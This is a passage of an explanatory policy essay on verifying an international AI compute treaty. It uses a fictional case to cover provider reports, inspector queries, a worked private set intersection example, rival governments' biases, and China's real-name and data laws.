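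Numbered receipts would make it harder for a government to suppress reports. Each time a provider filed a report with its government, it would send the treaty body a receipt with a serial number and no customer details. If the body had the receipt for Sudcloud's report 17 but not the report itself, it could ask Sudria for the report. Receipts would not help if Sudria had told Sudcloud in advance not to file.

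Suspicion reports are also difficult to check because the provider selects the evidence. Quill could omit accounts that did not fit its theory, or describe a competitor's ordinary programming work as copying. Inspectors could check for this by asking for a random sample of similar accounts that Quill had not reported. If the unreported accounts looked much the same, the accusation would be weak. Among reports on individual API accounts, false alarms could also easily outnumber correct reports.

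### Asking providers about a named suspect

If the records stay with providers, inspectors need a lead before they can use them. Suppose a defector tells the treaty body that Pine works for Larch. Inspectors ask cloud providers in all member states whether they have rented more than 5,000 chips to either organisation. Norcloud and Sudcloud say yes and give the dates and numbers, which show that the two rentals together may have broken the cap. No provider has to hand over a list of innocent customers, but without the defector the inspectors would probably never have heard of Pine.

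The recipient of each question also learns whom the inspectors suspect. If the question to Sudcloud goes through Sudria's government, Veria may hear about it the same day. Inspectors could mix Pine's name with 99 others, but a government that knew about Pine would recognise it at once.

A provider can also lie more easily when answering a question than when making a declaration. If it declares its customers every quarter, it has to say who they are before it knows what inspectors will ask. If Sudcloud only had to answer questions, it could wait to be asked about Pine and then deny any dealings with it. If Sudcloud also gave the treaty body a digital fingerprint of its customer records each quarter, inspectors at its office could tell if it had since deleted Pine, but not if it had recorded a false customer from the start.

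The defector might also not come forward until Quill had deleted the prompts. A query could require the provider to keep whatever data remained while an independent checker decided whether inspectors could read it.

If an answer seemed false, the treaty body would need the power to visit. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. With so few visits available, it would make sense to send questions first.

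### Matching customer lists without exchanging them

Norcloud and Sudcloud might discover that they share a customer if they compared their customer lists, but competitors don't want to share them, and antitrust law may discourage it. Heim and colleagues call for a way to exchange such information while protecting privacy. One candidate is private set intersection, which lets two parties find the entries on both their lists without revealing the rest.

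Suppose for now that Larch used its own name with both Norcloud and Sudcloud. Norcloud also serves a bank, and Sudcloud also serves a hospital. The two cloud companies agree on a public rule that turns each customer's registration number into a small number: 6 for Larch, 10 for the bank and 13 for the hospital. In every calculation they divide the result by 23 and keep only the remainder.

1. Norcloud picks a secret number, 3, and raises each of its entries to that power. Larch's 6 becomes 216, which leaves a remainder of 9. The bank's 10 becomes 1,000, which leaves 11. Norcloud sends 9 and 11 to Sudcloud.
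2. Sudcloud does the same with its own secret number, 5. Larch's 6 becomes 2 and the hospital's 13 becomes 4. Sudcloud sends 2 and 4 to Norcloud.
3. Each company applies its own secret to the numbers it received. Sudcloud turns 9 and 11 into 8 and 5. Norcloud turns 2 and 4 into 8 and 18.
4. They compare the results. The number 8 appears on both lists, and each company can trace it back to Larch by its position on the list.

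The method works because raising a number to the third power and then the fifth gives the same answer as raising it to the fifth and then the third. The bank and the hospital become 5 and 18, which the other company cannot decode without the missing secret. With numbers this small, anyone could guess the secrets, so real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits or an equivalent method.

A treaty body could also use a version in which only the inspectors learn the result. The inspectors would enter their list of suspects, and Norcloud would enter its list of customers. The inspectors would learn which suspects were customers, but Norcloud would not learn whom they suspected. This would remove much of the risk that a suspect is warned.

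It would not expose Pine, because Larch and Pine have different registration numbers and the companies would find no match. Matching the ultimate parents would also fail if Veria had hidden its ownership. The companies could try matching payment accounts or network addresses, which a front company may forget to change, but unrelated customers sometimes share a network address.

The parties can also enter false lists. Norcloud could add the names of 1,000 companies it had never served and find out which of them were Sudcloud's customers. Sudcloud could leave Larch off its list, and no match would appear. The method reduces what honest parties reveal, but it does little to detect false lists, so inspectors would have to check samples of the lists against contracts and payments.

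### When the provider's government is a rival

Norland and Quill, which competes with Larch, both have an interest in the verdict on Veria, so they could exaggerate the copying or report Veria's laboratories more diligently than their own. Sudria has the opposite bias. Norland would also gain commercially from reading the reports, even if Larch had done nothing wrong.

The allies' records may therefore be the better evidence. If Sudcloud's files showed that Pine was training a model with Larch, Veria could hardly claim that a hostile government had invented the evidence. A treaty could require evidence from a second country, preferably one that has no dispute with the accused state, before the body announced a violation. But a state could then protect itself by renting only from providers in friendly countries.

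Reporting to a different government would not remove the problem. Heim and colleagues suggest that US providers could report to the government of the country where the customer is based, to reduce privacy disputes with allies. That might work well for a private German company, but in the fictional case, Norcloud would be reporting Larch to Veria, which had ordered the violation.

A provider could send its reports to the treaty body and its own government at the same time. The government could then not hold back or edit a report without the body noticing. The provider could still lie, and Heim and colleagues warn that the temptation to do so is unusually strong when a cloud company and an AI developer are the same firm or have close financial ties. They suggest whistleblower schemes and rules to keep the cloud and AI businesses independent of each other.

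The treaty body may not be neutral either. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, it would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This would help two suspicious rivals check each other's compliance. But if the material included customer lists, each would also receive the other's commercial records and those of every other member. A challenge inspection would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which would initially consist of those two countries, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres, however strong the evidence in a provider's report.

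Each country has reason to doubt that the other's companies could keep treaty information secret from their own government. Heim and colleagues note that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges citizens and companies to assist intelligence work when directed. They also report that in 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts.

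### Reciprocity and China's real-name rules

China would presumably insist that its companies' duties be no heavier than those of American companies. Chinese companies are better prepared in one respect, because they must already identify their users. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to obtain users' real identities before providing services such as internet access, telephone lines and online publishing, and to keep network logs for at least six months. Since January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI-generated text, images and sound, have required providers to verify users by methods such as a mobile phone number, a national identity number or an organisation's registration code.

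A Chinese AI company may therefore know more about its domestic users' identities than an American one, which usually has only an email address and a payment card. But the rules serve domestic control of online speech, and they leave out information an inspector needs. They do not require a cloud company to record how many operations a customer performed. A state laboratory or front company can have a valid registration code, and the code does not reveal a hidden owner. It is also less clear how far the rules help with foreign customers who use a Chinese company's data centres abroad.

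China's Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The law lets the authorities handle foreign requests under treaties, so China could probably approve a reporting system by joining the treaty that creates it. The United States would need more new rules requiring companies to identify their customers, while China would mainly need to let the records leave the country and add figures on computing to them. Chinese users would have particular reason to fear the national authority between providers and the treaty body, since the same records can identify government critics.

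A reporting duty worded the same for every country could still reveal more about some countries' laboratories than others. If American laboratories trained mostly in their own data centres while Chinese laboratories rented chips abroad, a duty that covered only rentals would mainly expose the Chinese ones. Heim and colleagues propose a rule to stop companies from escaping oversight by classifying their computing as internal, and a treaty would need the same rule.

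API reports would probably be lopsided too. Leading American companies keep their best models on their own machines, so a Chinese laboratory that copies one through its API leaves traces with the American provider. Many of the strongest Chinese models have public weights, which an American company can download and copy without leaving an API record in China. Beijing would be accepting a duty that mostly produced evidence against Chinese laboratories. It might want something in return, such as easier access to chips, or declarations of large training runs in American companies' own data centres.
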